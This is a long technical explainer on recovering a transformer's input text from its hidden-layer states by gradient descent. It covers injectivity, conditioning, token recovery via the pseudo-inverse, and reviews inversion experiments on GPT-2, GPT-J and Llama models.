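# Reconstructing a Transformer's Input from Its Hidden Layers by Gradient Descent

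## What does it mean for an input to survive in a hidden layer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, converts a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The layers between the input and the final prediction are the hidden layers. Reconstruction by gradient descent is a way to measure how much of the text a hidden layer still holds. A researcher records the vectors that the layer produces for some text, then starts again from a random input. Gradient descent changes that input in many small steps, chosen to bring the layer's vectors closer to the recorded ones. At the end, the researcher counts how many of the original words the process has recovered.

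An input can survive in a hidden layer in more than one sense, so two published results that look contradictory can both be right. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) reports that a transformer's hidden layers retain "not very much" of the information that identifies the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different texts almost never give the same hidden vectors, which seems to mean that nothing is lost. Whether the text survives matters for privacy, since anyone who stores such vectors may in effect be storing the text.

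### One sentence through a transformer

GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. One test sentence in Badger (2023), *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, is "The sky is blue.", which has five tokens, including the full stop.

A token starts out as a mere index into the vocabulary. GPT-2 replaces each index with a vector of 768 numbers, the token's embedding, from a table that it learned in training. The sentence is now a grid of 5 by 768 numbers. The embedding of "blue" is the same wherever the word stands, so GPT-2 adds a further vector that depends only on the position. (Later models such as Llama bring position in during the attention step instead.)

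Twelve layers follow, all of the same build. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ as $x_i^l$. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, a layer does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

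Attn is attention, the step that moves information between positions. For the position of "blue", it computes a score against each position up to and including "blue", turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of transformed versions of those positions' vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. FFN is the feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. A matrix expands the vector to four times its width, a nonlinear function acts on each number, and another matrix brings the width back to 768.

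Normalization comes before each of the two steps. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The vectors (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (2, 4, 6) therefore come out the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The differences between them are lost only to the step that follows, because the layer adds that step's result to the unnormalized vector. This addition is the residual connection, shown by the plus sign in both equations.

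Adding an update to a vector does not necessarily preserve all the information in the vector, although *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it does. If the update happened to equal minus the vector, the sum would be zero whatever the input was. Nikolaou and colleagues list this kind of cancellation among the reasons people have expected transformers to lose information.

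Each $x_i^l$ is a hidden state. Every position has one at each layer, so this sentence has sixty. After the last layer, GPT-2 normalizes the state at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a probability for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens.

Attention at position $i$ stops at $i$ because of how these models are trained. In a single pass, the model predicts the next token at every position, so in "sky is blue" the correct answer at "is" is "blue". If the state at "is" could draw on the state at "blue", the model could copy the answer instead of learning to predict it. To prevent this, a mask sets the attention weight of every later position to zero. When the model generates text, the later tokens do not exist yet anyway. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the feed-forward part handles each position separately, so the hidden states that attention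 draws on are the only channel between positions. The states at "sky" are therefore identical whether the sentence continues with "is blue" or "fell".

### All the states, or only the last one

Because of this one-way flow, the choice of starting vectors matters. The full set of hidden states is one layer's output at all positions, here five vectors. Each vector is a sum that directly includes its own token's embedding, so a search can use local information at every position. The last-token state is the single vector at the final position. It is the only one that depends on all five tokens, but any information it contains about "The" and "sky" reached it through attention.

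A single hidden vector has enough room to encode the input. Picking one token out of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so the five tokens take about 78. A vector of 768 numbers at 32-bit precision has 24,576 bits, and even GPT-2's longest permitted input, 1,024 tokens, needs only about 16,000. But having enough bits doesn't guarantee that the network produces a distinct vector for each text.

### Determined, recoverable, used

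People easily confuse three meanings of the claim that a text survives in layer 8. The first is that the hidden states determine the text, so that no other text would have produced them. The second is that a particular procedure can recover the text from them. The third is that the model uses what is left of the text when it predicts the next token.

Whether a state determines its input depends on the map from texts to states. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, and two inputs that share an output are called a collision. Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens a, b and c, with the one-number embeddings 1, 2 and 3, and every input is two tokens long, so there are nine possible inputs. Suppose also that the state at the first position is the first token's number, and the state at the second position is the sum of the two numbers. Then ab and ba collide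 because both have the last-token state 3, and ac, bb and ca collide at 4. The states at both positions, taken together, are different for all nine inputs. For example, they are (1, 3) for ab and (2, 3) for ba. If the model instead multiplies the second token's number by three before adding, the last-token states run from 4 to 12, with a different state for each input, so the last-token state alone is enough to identify the input.

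In this toy example, the full set of states is injective even where the last-token state is not. The opposite cannot happen, because a transformer computes its final last-token state from the full set of states at any earlier layer. If the final state is different for every text, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved it almost surely is, the full set must be too.

Whether a function is injective also depends on which inputs are allowed. Squaring is injective on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but not on all numbers, since 2 and −2 both give 4. Likewise, transformers contain many steps, including normalization, that are many-to-one on arbitrary vectors. If the inputs are limited to sequences of real tokens, there are only finitely many of them, and they are much easier to keep distinct. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, makes the same distinction and grants that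 practically all language models are invertible over a finite collection of texts, because distinct inputs almost always have distinct outputs.

Even if a hidden layer determines its input, recovering that input may be impractical. The product of two large primes determines both primes, for example, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computing. Badger therefore adds a practical sense of "invertible", which requires that somebody be able to find and run the inverse with a feasible amount of computing. He sets the limit at about 96 hours on a V100, an older data-center chip, while admitting that feasibility is "in the eye of the beholder".

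If a fixed procedure that uses only the hidden states returns the right text for every text in a collection, then no two of those texts have the same hidden states, because identical states would have led to identical answers. If the procedure fails, the states may be ambiguous, or the procedure may be bad. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) do not address the second possibility. They define what a layer represents by what a readout can recover from it, and they choose gradient search as the readout because they say it will retrieve input information "present anywhere in the feature". That is true only if the search always finds the match, which gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee. In their experiments, the search recovered nearly the whole text from noisy versions of lower-layer states in BERT and OPT-350m, language models from Google and Meta,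 but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 may represent its input less robustly, or the search may work less well on it, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

Use is the loosest of the three, and there are reasons to expect a model to retain information about its input that it barely uses. Badger argues that predicting the next token usually takes only a handful of the earlier ones, so training does little to make a model preserve the rest accurately. *Language Model Inversion*, by Morris, Zhao and colleagues, reports a relevant test. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which gives most of its weight to the likely tokens, and by the number of bits that changed when the probabilities were written at 16-bit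 precision. Far from the replaced word, the KL divergence fell towards zero, but many bits still differed. The probabilities of very unlikely tokens therefore still carried information about the original word. Since the model computes those probabilities from the last-token state, that state must have carried the information too, recoverable in principle but with almost no effect on what the model writes next.

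### From images to text

The method comes from computer vision. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) wanted to know what information the layers of an image classifier preserve. They took the code that the classifier computes for a photograph, started from random noise and used gradient descent to find an image with the same code. Others had inverted small neural networks in similar ways, but Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the idea to the deep networks of their day and added a penalty that steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. Several layers kept photographically accurate detail. From the 1,000 numbers near the end of the network, they obtained five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph that were practically equivalent to the classifier. This early work on images therefore already showed collisions or near-collisions,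 where different inputs have the same or almost the same code.

Different inversion methods can give different impressions of what survives in the same layer. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to invert a classifier's layers, and it could restore colors and rough contours even from the final class probabilities.

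Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, used the search to measure information by testing how far the reconstruction departs from the original as the layer gets deeper. With a photograph of a Dalmatian and the classifier ResNet50, reconstructions from the early layers showed the dog with its exact spots, while those from the two deepest groups of layers showed a dog with different spots. The first of those two groups outputs over 369,000 numbers for an image of 268,203, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference there either. When Badger tracked the search in an untrained copy of the network, the distance between the layer's output and its target shrank exponentially while the image moved further from the original.

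Badger offered two explanations for poor reconstructions. Some steps in the network are many-to-one, so different inputs give the same output. Others are poorly conditioned, meaning that a layer stretches some directions of its input far more than others. A change along a weakly stretched direction hardly alters the output, so a search can find an input that matches the output very closely but is still far from the original. Poor conditioning can therefore ruin a reconstruction even when no two inputs give exactly the same output. Badger also stated his main assumption, that a poor reconstruction indicates missing information only if the gradient descent is powerful enough to produce any image.

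Badger extended the method to GPT-2 in 2023. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, had already tried to recover text from sentence embeddings, single vectors that each stand for a whole sentence, out of concern for privacy. Using gradient descent in some attacks and trained models in others, they recovered 50 to 70 percent of the words, but did not try to restore the word order. Badger added the question of how much of the input survives at each layer.

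Text is harder to reconstruct than an image. If a pixel's brightness is 141 instead of 140, nobody can see the error, and a search can move gradually from one value to the other. But tokens with neighboring numbers are unrelated, and no token lies halfway between "blue" and "green", so there is no gradient with respect to a token number. Trying every sequence is impractical, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. The search therefore has to run over something continuous. Song and Raghunathan let each position hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, while Badger let the embeddings take any value during the search and converted them back to tokens at the end.

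The search spends nearly all its time at points that correspond to no text. GPT-2's embeddings are 50,257 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and the proof that different texts get different states covers only sequences of those points. Between them, the many-to-one steps can give different inputs the same state, and poor conditioning can make distant inputs hard to tell apart. A mistake shows up as a wrong word rather than as blur. When Badger searched through two untrained GPT-2 layers for "The sky is blue.", one result was "The sky is tragedies."

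Because tokens are discrete, a search can return the right token even if it only gets close to that token's embedding. Badger (2024) found that adding a little random noise to embeddings typically doesn't change the tokens they convert back to.

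## How does gradient descent rebuild an input from a hidden layer?

Badger's method is a joint search: it adjusts the embeddings at all positions of the unknown text together.

Suppose the text is "The sky is blue." and the layer is the fourth in GPT-2. The researcher runs the sentence through the model once and keeps the full set of hidden states at that layer, 5 by 768 or 3,840 numbers. These are the target. The search has the target and the model's weights to work with, and the shape of the target gives away the number of tokens. In place of the sentence's embeddings it starts with 3,840 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/20, and changes them step by step. In the masked-mixer paper, Badger writes one step as

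$$e_{n+1} = e_n - \eta_n \nabla_{e_n} \lVert O_l(e_n) - O_l(e) \rVert_1$$

Here $e$ stands for the true embeddings, $e_n$ for the current guess, and $O_l$ for the part of the model that turns embeddings into the states of layer $l$. The double bars with subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all 3,840 numbers. The gradient, $\nabla$, gives how fast that distance changes as each number in the guess changes. Backpropagation computes it, as in training, but the weights stay fixed and only the guess changes. The learning rate $\eta_n$ sets the step size. It falls linearly to a tenth of its initial value over $N = 500$ steps, a number Badger says he set "somewhat arbitrarily".

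Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a wrong guess for "The" disturbs the hidden states at all five positions, while a wrong guess for the full stop disturbs only the last. Errors at the start of the text therefore make later tokens harder to correct.

### From embeddings back to tokens

After the last step, the guess is still a grid of numbers. The search first subtracts GPT-2's position vectors, which anyone with the model's weights can look up. The result should resemble token embeddings, which the search then has to identify.

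Put the embeddings of all 50,257 tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$. If $a$ is a list of 50,257 numbers with a one at the chosen token and zeros elsewhere, then $Wa$ is that token's embedding. Going backward is ambiguous, because infinitely many lists $a$ give the same 768 numbers. The Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, $W^+$, picks the list whose squares have the smallest sum. The search computes

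$$a_N = W^+(e_N - p)$$

where $p$ holds the position vectors, and takes the token with the largest entry at each position (the argmax).

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). For the vector (1, 0), the pseudo-inverse returns the weights 2/3 for A, −1/3 for B and 1/3 for C. The embeddings multiplied by these weights add up to (1, 0), and A has the largest weight, so the answer is A. For GPT-2's trained embeddings, Badger's *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* reports a weight of about 0.01 for the right token and typically 0.001 or less for the others.

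The token with the largest weight from the pseudo-inverse isn't always the nearest one. For example, if two tokens have the one-number embeddings 1 and 2, the pseudo-inverse converts the first token's embedding to the weights 0.2 and 0.4, so the argmax picks the second token. Badger checked that encoding a sentence with GPT-2 and converting it straight back returns the same tokens, so this doesn't seem to cause trouble in GPT-2.

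To score the result, Badger uses the normalized Hamming distance. If $x$ is the original, $y$ the reconstruction and $n$ the number of tokens, it is

$$h(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i : x_i \neq y_i\}\bigr|$$

which is the share of positions with the wrong token. Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length, doesn't count. "The sky is tragedies." has one wrong token in five, so $h$ is 0.2 and the token accuracy, $1 - h$, is 0.8. The score gives no credit for a near miss, such as "this" for "This", or for the right word in the wrong place. In one of Badger's experiments, a search through a single untrained attention step of Llama returned "blue is The sky". All four words are there, and all four count as errors.

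### A network that should be easy to invert

A method with this many parts needs a test on a case where it should recover the input. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* describes a small untrained network without attention for this test. The network joins the embeddings of the whole sentence into one long vector, expands the vector to four times its length, applies GELU (a smooth nonlinear function common in transformers), and multiplies the result by a second matrix that keeps the expanded length. The network should preserve all the information in the input because it has more outputs than inputs, provided that GELU doesn't map too many numbers to nearly zero.

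The target was "This is a prompt sentence." At step 20, the guess was gibberish when converted to text. By step 45, "a prompt" was in the right place, and by step 50 the only error was "this" instead of "This". At step 60 the reconstruction was exact. The gradient, the random start and the pseudo-inverse therefore work together as they should, at least on a shallow network.

Badger then narrowed the last layer so that it had as many outputs as the network had inputs. The reconstructions were no longer reliable. One came back as "this adolesc a prompt sentence." In another, only "this" and "sentence." were recognizable. He attributes this to non-invertibility, since the layer now had four times as many inputs as outputs.

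The narrowing made the network much worse conditioned, which could explain the misses without any collisions and is a likelier explanation than collisions. The last layer receives only vectors that the first layer can produce, and the network as a whole still has as many outputs as inputs. Without GELU, the narrowed network would amount to one random square matrix, which is almost certainly invertible. But a random square matrix of this size typically stretches some directions thousands of times more than others, while the original network, also without GELU, would stretch no direction more than about nine times as much as any other.

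Badger ran a cleaner version of the test in the 2022 vision paper, feeding a picture of 2,523 numbers through networks with no nonlinear functions. When the first hidden layer had 1,000 or 2,000 numbers, some information was certainly lost. More steps kept bringing the output closer to its target, but the distance between the reconstructed picture and the original increased slightly. With hidden layers wider than the input, both distances fell toward zero.

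### Conditioning

Suppose the layer multiplies the first coordinate of the earlier tokens A, B and C by 2 and the second by 0.1. The states are then (2, 0) for A, (0, 0.1) for B and (2, 0.1) for C. No two are the same, so the layer is injective.

The target is the state of A, and the search starts at (0, 0.9). To keep the arithmetic simple, let it minimize the squared distance instead of the L1 distance, with a constant learning rate of 0.1. For a guess $(x, y)$ the loss is

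$$(2x - 2)^2 + (0.1y)^2$$

and its gradient is $(8(x - 1),\ 0.02y)$. Each step therefore multiplies the error in the first coordinate by $1 - 0.1 \times 8 = 0.2$, and the error in the second by $1 - 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.998$.

| Step | Guess | Squared distance to the target state | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.900) | 4.008 | B |
| 3 | (0.992, 0.895) | 0.0083 | C |
| 50 | (1.000, 0.814) | 0.0066 | C |
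| 294 | (1.000, 0.4996) | 0.0025 | A |

The loss falls by 99.8 percent within three steps, then hardly changes. The answer doesn't become A until the second coordinate falls below 0.5, which takes 294 steps. Someone who watched only the loss might well stop at step 50 and report that the layer had confused A with C. Replacing the nearest-token rule with the pseudo-inverse wouldn't help, because both give the same tokens here.

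*Why Momentum Really Works*, an explainer on gradient descent, gives the general rule for bowl-shaped losses like this one. Each step multiplies the error along each principal direction of the bowl by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the example, it is $8 / 0.02 = 400$, the square of the ratio between the layer's two stretches.

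A higher learning rate helps only up to a point. Above 0.25, the first coordinate would overshoot by more at every step and never settle. Even at 0.24, the search needs 123 steps to reach A. The direction that the layer stretches most limits the learning rate, and at that rate the search moves slowly along the direction that the layer stretches least. This fits Badger's experience with images, where the best learning rates ranged from about 1/2 for the first layers of ResNet50 to 1/1000 for the deepest.

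Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, in effect replaces the condition number with its square root. With the best settings, the error in the example would eventually shrink by nearly 10 percent a step instead of 0.5 percent. Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each coordinate separately, would also help because the weak direction in the example is one of the coordinates. In a real layer, the weak directions are generally mixtures of many coordinates, so scaling each coordinate separately can't correct for them as easily.

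Depth can make gradient descent much slower. Adding a second layer like the first changes the stretches to 4 and 0.01 and raises the condition number to 160,000. No stable learning rate then reaches A in fewer than about 47,000 steps, even though the two layers still give every token its own state. Real layers needn't shrink the same directions each time, and the residual connection reduces the effect, so this toy example doesn't predict how many steps GPT-2 would need. But in Badger's networks without nonlinear functions, the deeper ones also gave worse pictures after a fixed number of steps, and their pictures approached the original with more steps.

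He also measured how badly conditioned such a network can be. When the network had three layers, each as wide as the input, he could invert it exactly by linear algebra, though only in 64-bit arithmetic. He then shifted the output by tiny random amounts and computed the input that would produce each shifted output. Nearly all of these inputs were more than a million times further from the original input than a slightly noisy copy of it was.

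The obvious way to tell poor conditioning from a collision is to run the search for longer, which can fix only poor conditioning. Badger adds that if the input distance grows while the output distance shrinks, as in ResNet50, a collision is the better explanation, because poor conditioning should only slow the search. This pattern is weaker evidence in a nonlinear network, where the search can move towards a distant input whose output matches the target closely but not exactly.

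### When is the match close enough?

The method also needs a standard for when the search has matched the target states. Badger adds a little Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 1/20, to the true embedding and measures how far the layer's output moves:

$$\epsilon = \lVert O_l(e + \text{noise}) - O_l(e) \rVert_1$$

The search succeeds when its own output distance falls below $\epsilon$. Noise this slight usually leaves the tokens unchanged, so he interprets a guess that passes as nearly equivalent to the original for the model.

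If the output distance stays above $\epsilon$, the search hasn't finished, and its wrong tokens can't be used to judge the layer. A distance below $\epsilon$ is less conclusive, because the noise spreads over all directions, including those that the layer stretches most. In the example with A, B and C, noise of 0.05 in both coordinates moves the state by 0.1 and 0.005, a squared distance of about 0.010. The search gets below that after three steps but needs another 291 to find the right token.

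*Sentence Representation with Language Models* reports a similar result for GPT-2. A search through one block (a single layer of the model) passed the test after 100 steps with the reconstruction "Engine casino ozlf Territ". Yet searches of 1,000 steps or more through one untrained block sometimes returned "The sky is blue." exactly, and more often as the number of steps rose. The gibberish at step 100 was an intermediate result of the search, so it can't be used to tell what information the block had lost.

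Where the researcher measures the distance also affects the speed of the search. In many of these early experiments, Badger sent the block's output through GPT-2's final matrix and compared the next-token scores. When he removed that matrix from one trained block and compared the states directly, the search passed the test in less than a hundredth of the steps, but the reconstructions were still gibberish.

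### Searching over the whole vocabulary

A search can also adjust one number for every token in the vocabulary, which means 50,257 numbers at each position instead of 768. It multiplies them by $W$ to get the embedding. At the end it picks the token with the largest number at each position, so it doesn't need a pseudo-inverse. *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* calls this direct input representation. In trained GPT-2, this method failed to recover the input even through a single block and even with a vocabulary of about 20 permitted words.

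The random start is a reason to distrust this result, regardless of what the block preserves. Every gradient passes back through $W$, so it can only change the 50,257 numbers along 768 independent directions. The random start stays unchanged in the other 49,489. It has a standard deviation of 0.05, while the entry that marks the right token in GPT-2 is only about 0.01. Even if the embedding were matched perfectly, which number is largest would depend mostly on the noise.

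The published reconstructions fit this pattern. Badger lists the five highest-scoring tokens at each position. For the last position, "windshield", "Genie" and "consumers" appear in the lists for trained GPT-2, an untrained model more than ten times its size, and a trained block with untrained embeddings. Three such different networks would be unlikely to produce the same words unless the reconstructions started from the same random input.

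The direct search did better on the 7-billion-parameter Llama when Badger switched to a distance based on angles. It recovered "This is a prompt sentence" with one wrong word, "hasta" for "a". This may be partly because Llama has wider embeddings and a smaller vocabulary, which leave a smaller share of the search's starting point unchanged. The search still failed on nearly every one-word input, returning "que" for "George", "The", "when" and "clearly".

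Song and Raghunathan used an older method that searches over the vocabulary with weighted mixtures, where the weights must be positive and sum to one. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) compares this method with a search on embeddings in Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. At the second layer, the mixture search recovered no tokens, while the embedding search reached an F1 score of 88 percent and recovered 53 percent of the texts exactly. F1 combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of returned tokens that are correct.

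The embedding search in that study tended to find vectors that were longer than any real token's embedding and converted to the wrong tokens. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the guess statistically similar to real embeddings. For deeper layers, they also changed the coordinates so that the search adjusts weights on 4,096 perpendicular directions, and they used a bounding function to keep the values small. At layer 8, this raised exact matches from 6 to 48 percent, though the F1 score fell from 88 to 83 percent. Rotating the coordinates makes no difference to plain gradient descent, so the gain presumably came from the bound or from how their Adam-type optimizer behaves in the new coordinates.

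One can also search as before and limit the vocabulary only at the end. When Badger permitted only the tokens of "The sky is blue.", with a trained GPT-2 block, the search recovered the sentence in the right order after 2,000 steps. The reconstruction failed, even after 20,000 steps, once the words of a slightly longer sentence were added.

### Other distances

With the squared distance, the search takes smaller steps as the error shrinks, but with the L1 distance it doesn't, because the gradient depends only on whether each number in the output is too high or too low. In the example with A, B and C, an L1 search at the same learning rate lowers the second coordinate by 0.01 at every step and reaches A after 41 steps instead of 294.

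However, the first coordinate can keep overshooting its target by as much as 0.2 after reaching it, which is a good reason to lower the learning rate as the search goes on. This overshooting may also explain an odd result in *Sentence Representation with Language Models*. Badger started one search on trained GPT-2 from a mixture of 99.9 percent true embedding and 0.1 percent noise, which would almost certainly have converted to the correct sentence, "This is a prompt sentence." After 1,000 steps, the output matched the target very closely, but "a" was the only correct word left.

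Badger also tried the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, which made no noticeable difference for trained GPT-2. Cosine distance compares only the angle between two sets of states and ignores their length. In the toy layer, (3, 0) would match the target perfectly, just as A does, because its state (6, 0) points the same way as (2, 0). In *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, a search on a trained GPT-2 block reached a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, but still returned nonsense. Mixing cosine and L1 distance did worse than L1 alone on an untrained block.

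On the embeddings of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, cosine distance worked much better, though erratically. With "The sky is blue" as the target, the search returned "WNWNWNWN". With a full stop added to the target, it returned "The sky is blue2". The mask guarantees that the first four states are the same with and without the full stop. Unless the extra state supplied the missing information, those four states were enough to recover the words, so "WNWNWNWN" more likely came from a failure of the search than from a lack of information in the layer.

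### Checking the answer

All these searches end with a vector and then guess which token it stands for. They could instead test each candidate token with a forward pass. In the example, the squared distance to the target is 0 for A, 4.01 for B and 0.01 for C, which identifies A as the input, whether the test follows 50 steps of search or none. The test also shows that the distance reached by the search isn't the distance of the token it returns. At step 50, the vector's squared distance to the target was 0.0066, smaller than C's.

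Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, build this check into a search on GPT-2 that recovers one token at a time. After gradient descent ends, they run up to 10,000 of the nearest tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded state. If none does, they keep the nearest. For texts recovered exactly, the summed error of the chosen tokens stayed around $10^{-11}$. A wrong token raised it by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the text, so the error is enough to identify a failed reconstruction without the original text.

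Their results also depended heavily on the settings. With up to 2,000 candidates to check, increasing the steps per token from 250 to 2,000 raised the share of ten-token texts recovered exactly from about 14 percent to 84 percent. Starting from zeros or from a random token's embedding worked better than starting from Gaussian noise, as Badger did. At some positions the search matched the state closely but still chose the wrong token, which they attribute to flat regions of the loss. For most of those errors, the right token was near the top of the candidate list.

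The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so a search can check the candidates for that token by themselves, then those for the second token given the first, and so on through the text. Trying every combination jointly isn't feasible, because 2,000 candidates for each of five positions give $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations.

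## How do depth, size and training change what is recovered?

Badger first tried the joint search on standard transformers in 2023, using GPT-2, GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters, or learned weights) and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Nearly every result is one reconstruction of one short sentence, usually "The sky is blue.", with no averages over texts or random starts. A correct token is still good evidence, since a random guess at a GPT-2 token would be right about once in 50,000 tries. A wrong token could come from the layer, the settings or an unlucky start, so it matters whether the search had reached Badger's threshold, an output distance smaller than that caused by adding slight noise to the true embedding.

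### GPT-2 before training

*Sentence Representation with Language Models* begins with an untrained GPT-2, cut off after its first block and followed by the output head, the matrix that turns a state into next-token scores. After a few hundred steps, one search returned "Lime Lime is blueactly". Longer searches returned "Terr sky is blue." and "cyclists sky is blue.", in which only the first token was wrong, even though every later state depends on it. Some searches of about 1,000 steps or more recovered the sentence exactly.

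The search recovered four of the five tokens through two blocks ("The sky is tragedies."). After 2,000 steps through all twelve blocks, it produced "coastline DVDs isIGHTweak" and "biologist Elephant Elephant Elephant Elephant" for two differently initialized networks, with only the "is" in the first string correct.

Badger reports that both twelve-block searches made the output distance small, and that both reconstructions led to the same next token as the original. But his yardstick is far too lenient for an untrained network. The standard setup gives untrained GPT-2 random embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the noise in the yardstick has a standard deviation of 0.05. The embeddings of two unrelated tokens typically differ by only about 0.028 in each coordinate. An unrelated five-token sentence is therefore closer to the original than the noisy copy is, and might well meet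 the yardstick. So the twelve-block searches may have stopped too early, even if they met it.

### GPT-2 after training

With one block and the output head, the search needed about a hundred times as many steps to meet the yardstick after training as before, and often it never met it. Badger suspected that rounding errors in the gradients were the cause, but switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic made no significant difference.

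The head slowed the search more than a hundredfold, although it loses no information about the state. It turns 768 numbers into 50,257, and as long as its matrix has full rank, different states always get different scores. But it can stretch some directions much more than others. A random matrix of this shape stretches no direction more than about 1.3 times as much as any other, so an untrained head should hardly slow the search. The trained head presumably stretches directions much less evenly. If so, poor conditioning alone made the search fail.

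Without the head, the search met the yardstick but returned "srfAttachPsyNetMessage Marketable srfAttach srfAttachPsyNetMessage". Badger concluded that trained GPT-2 can't distinguish English from gibberish. He also noticed that wrong answers from an untrained block are mostly ordinary words, while those from a trained block are fragments that almost never occur in text. He took this as a sign that training had at least moved plausible sentences away from the target.

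The step that converts embeddings to tokens is a more likely source of these odd tokens. Badger's small test network without attention also used GPT-2's trained embeddings, and its search produced "guiActiveUn" and "Cosponsors" before reconstructing the input perfectly. So with this embedding table, the pseudo-inverse seems to return odd tokens when a guess isn't yet close to the right embedding. In an untrained model the table is random, so every token is about equally likely to come up by mistake, and many of them are ordinary words.

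To test whether the trained embeddings caused the poor reconstructions, Badger put random ones in front of the trained block. The reconstructions were no better, and "PsyNetMessage" and "srfAttach" appeared again. With a random table, these two tokens would be no more likely than any others, so their reappearance suggests that the trained table still did the final conversion to tokens. If so, the test doesn't rule out the trained embeddings as the cause.

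The largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 blocks, did no better. A search through its first block met the yardstick within 20 steps. After 1,000 steps, the output distance was less than a sixth of what the yardstick required, but the text was still gibberish. For deeper layers, Badger doesn't report whether the searches met the yardstick. The reconstruction through 40 blocks was "iczisphere Dragonboundheit\\", and the one through all 48 was "COURisphere Dragonboundheit\\<". Searches through different numbers of blocks would be unlikely to produce the same wrong tokens unless they had started from the same random numbers and barely moved away from them.

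Since then, Słowikowski and Majewski have exactly recovered 97.5 percent of a set of ten-token texts from the last layer of the smallest trained GPT-2, the same model from which Badger got gibberish after one block. The model computes its last layer's states from the first block's, so the first block's states must also have determined those texts. According to a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, training doesn't introduce collisions either. Badger's gibberish from one trained block was therefore a failure of the search or of the conversion to tokens.

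### A vocabulary of five words

Badger's experiment with a restricted vocabulary had already suggested this. He recovered "The sky is blue." from one trained GPT-2 block when he allowed only that sentence's five tokens in the conversion. Five tokens in five positions allow 3,125 sequences, so he is unlikely to have recovered the sentence by chance. The search must have found vectors that pointed towards the right words, even though other tokens in the full vocabulary of 50,257 would have ranked higher.

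This also worked through four blocks, with many steps and some tuning of the learning rate. That result is a little weaker, because every setting Badger tried was another chance to recover the sentence. Through all twelve blocks, exact recovery was rare, even after he tuned the search to meet the standard.

The longer word list, which the search failed to recover even after 20,000 steps, comes from a sentence of about 13 tokens in *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, "The sky is blue or red depending on the time of day." With one trained block, the search returned "day or day blue or", with only "blue" in the correct position. With the same block before training, it recovered the whole sentence after 200 steps. With twelve blocks, it failed on both the trained and the untrained model.

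### GPT-J and Llama

GPT-J was the first trained model in which the search found some of the words when choosing from the whole vocabulary. Through one block, the search met the yardstick after 200 steps and returned "The skyeton resp cease", with "blue" as the third choice at the fourth position. The result still didn't identify the sentence after 2,000 steps. When the search chose from the list of 13 tokens, the result was "The sky is blue of".

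Llama did better. These are the results with L1 distance for "The sky is blue.":

| Llama model | Blocks | Steps | Reconstruction | Correct tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 500 | The sky isYS2 | 3 |
| 7B | 1 | 1,500 | The sky is blue2 | 4 |
| 7B | 12 | not given | havior skyichtetfiterson | 1 |
| 13B | 1 | 1,000 | the sky the blue | 2 |
| 13B | 1 | 2,000 | The sky is blue’ | 4 |
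| 13B | 2 | 2,000 | The sky is blue. | 5 |
| 30B | 1 | 500 | The sky is blue, then a sentence-break marker | 4 |
| 30B | 12 | not given | The sky Stage blueInd | 3 |
| 30B | 21 | not given | Finally sky established blue instead | 2 |

Badger concluded that larger models pass on information about the input more accurately. The words recovered correctly from the 30B model are evidence that its states at layer 12, and even at layer 21, contain those words. The evidence that it preserves the input better than the 7B model is much weaker, because it rests on a difference of two words in one sentence, and Badger doesn't say whether these searches met the yardstick. He gave both models the same number of steps at layer 12. At the first layer, the search needed 1,500 steps on the 7B model to get as many words right as it did in 500 on the 30B model, so part of the gap at layer 12 may be due to the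 search being slower on the 7B model.

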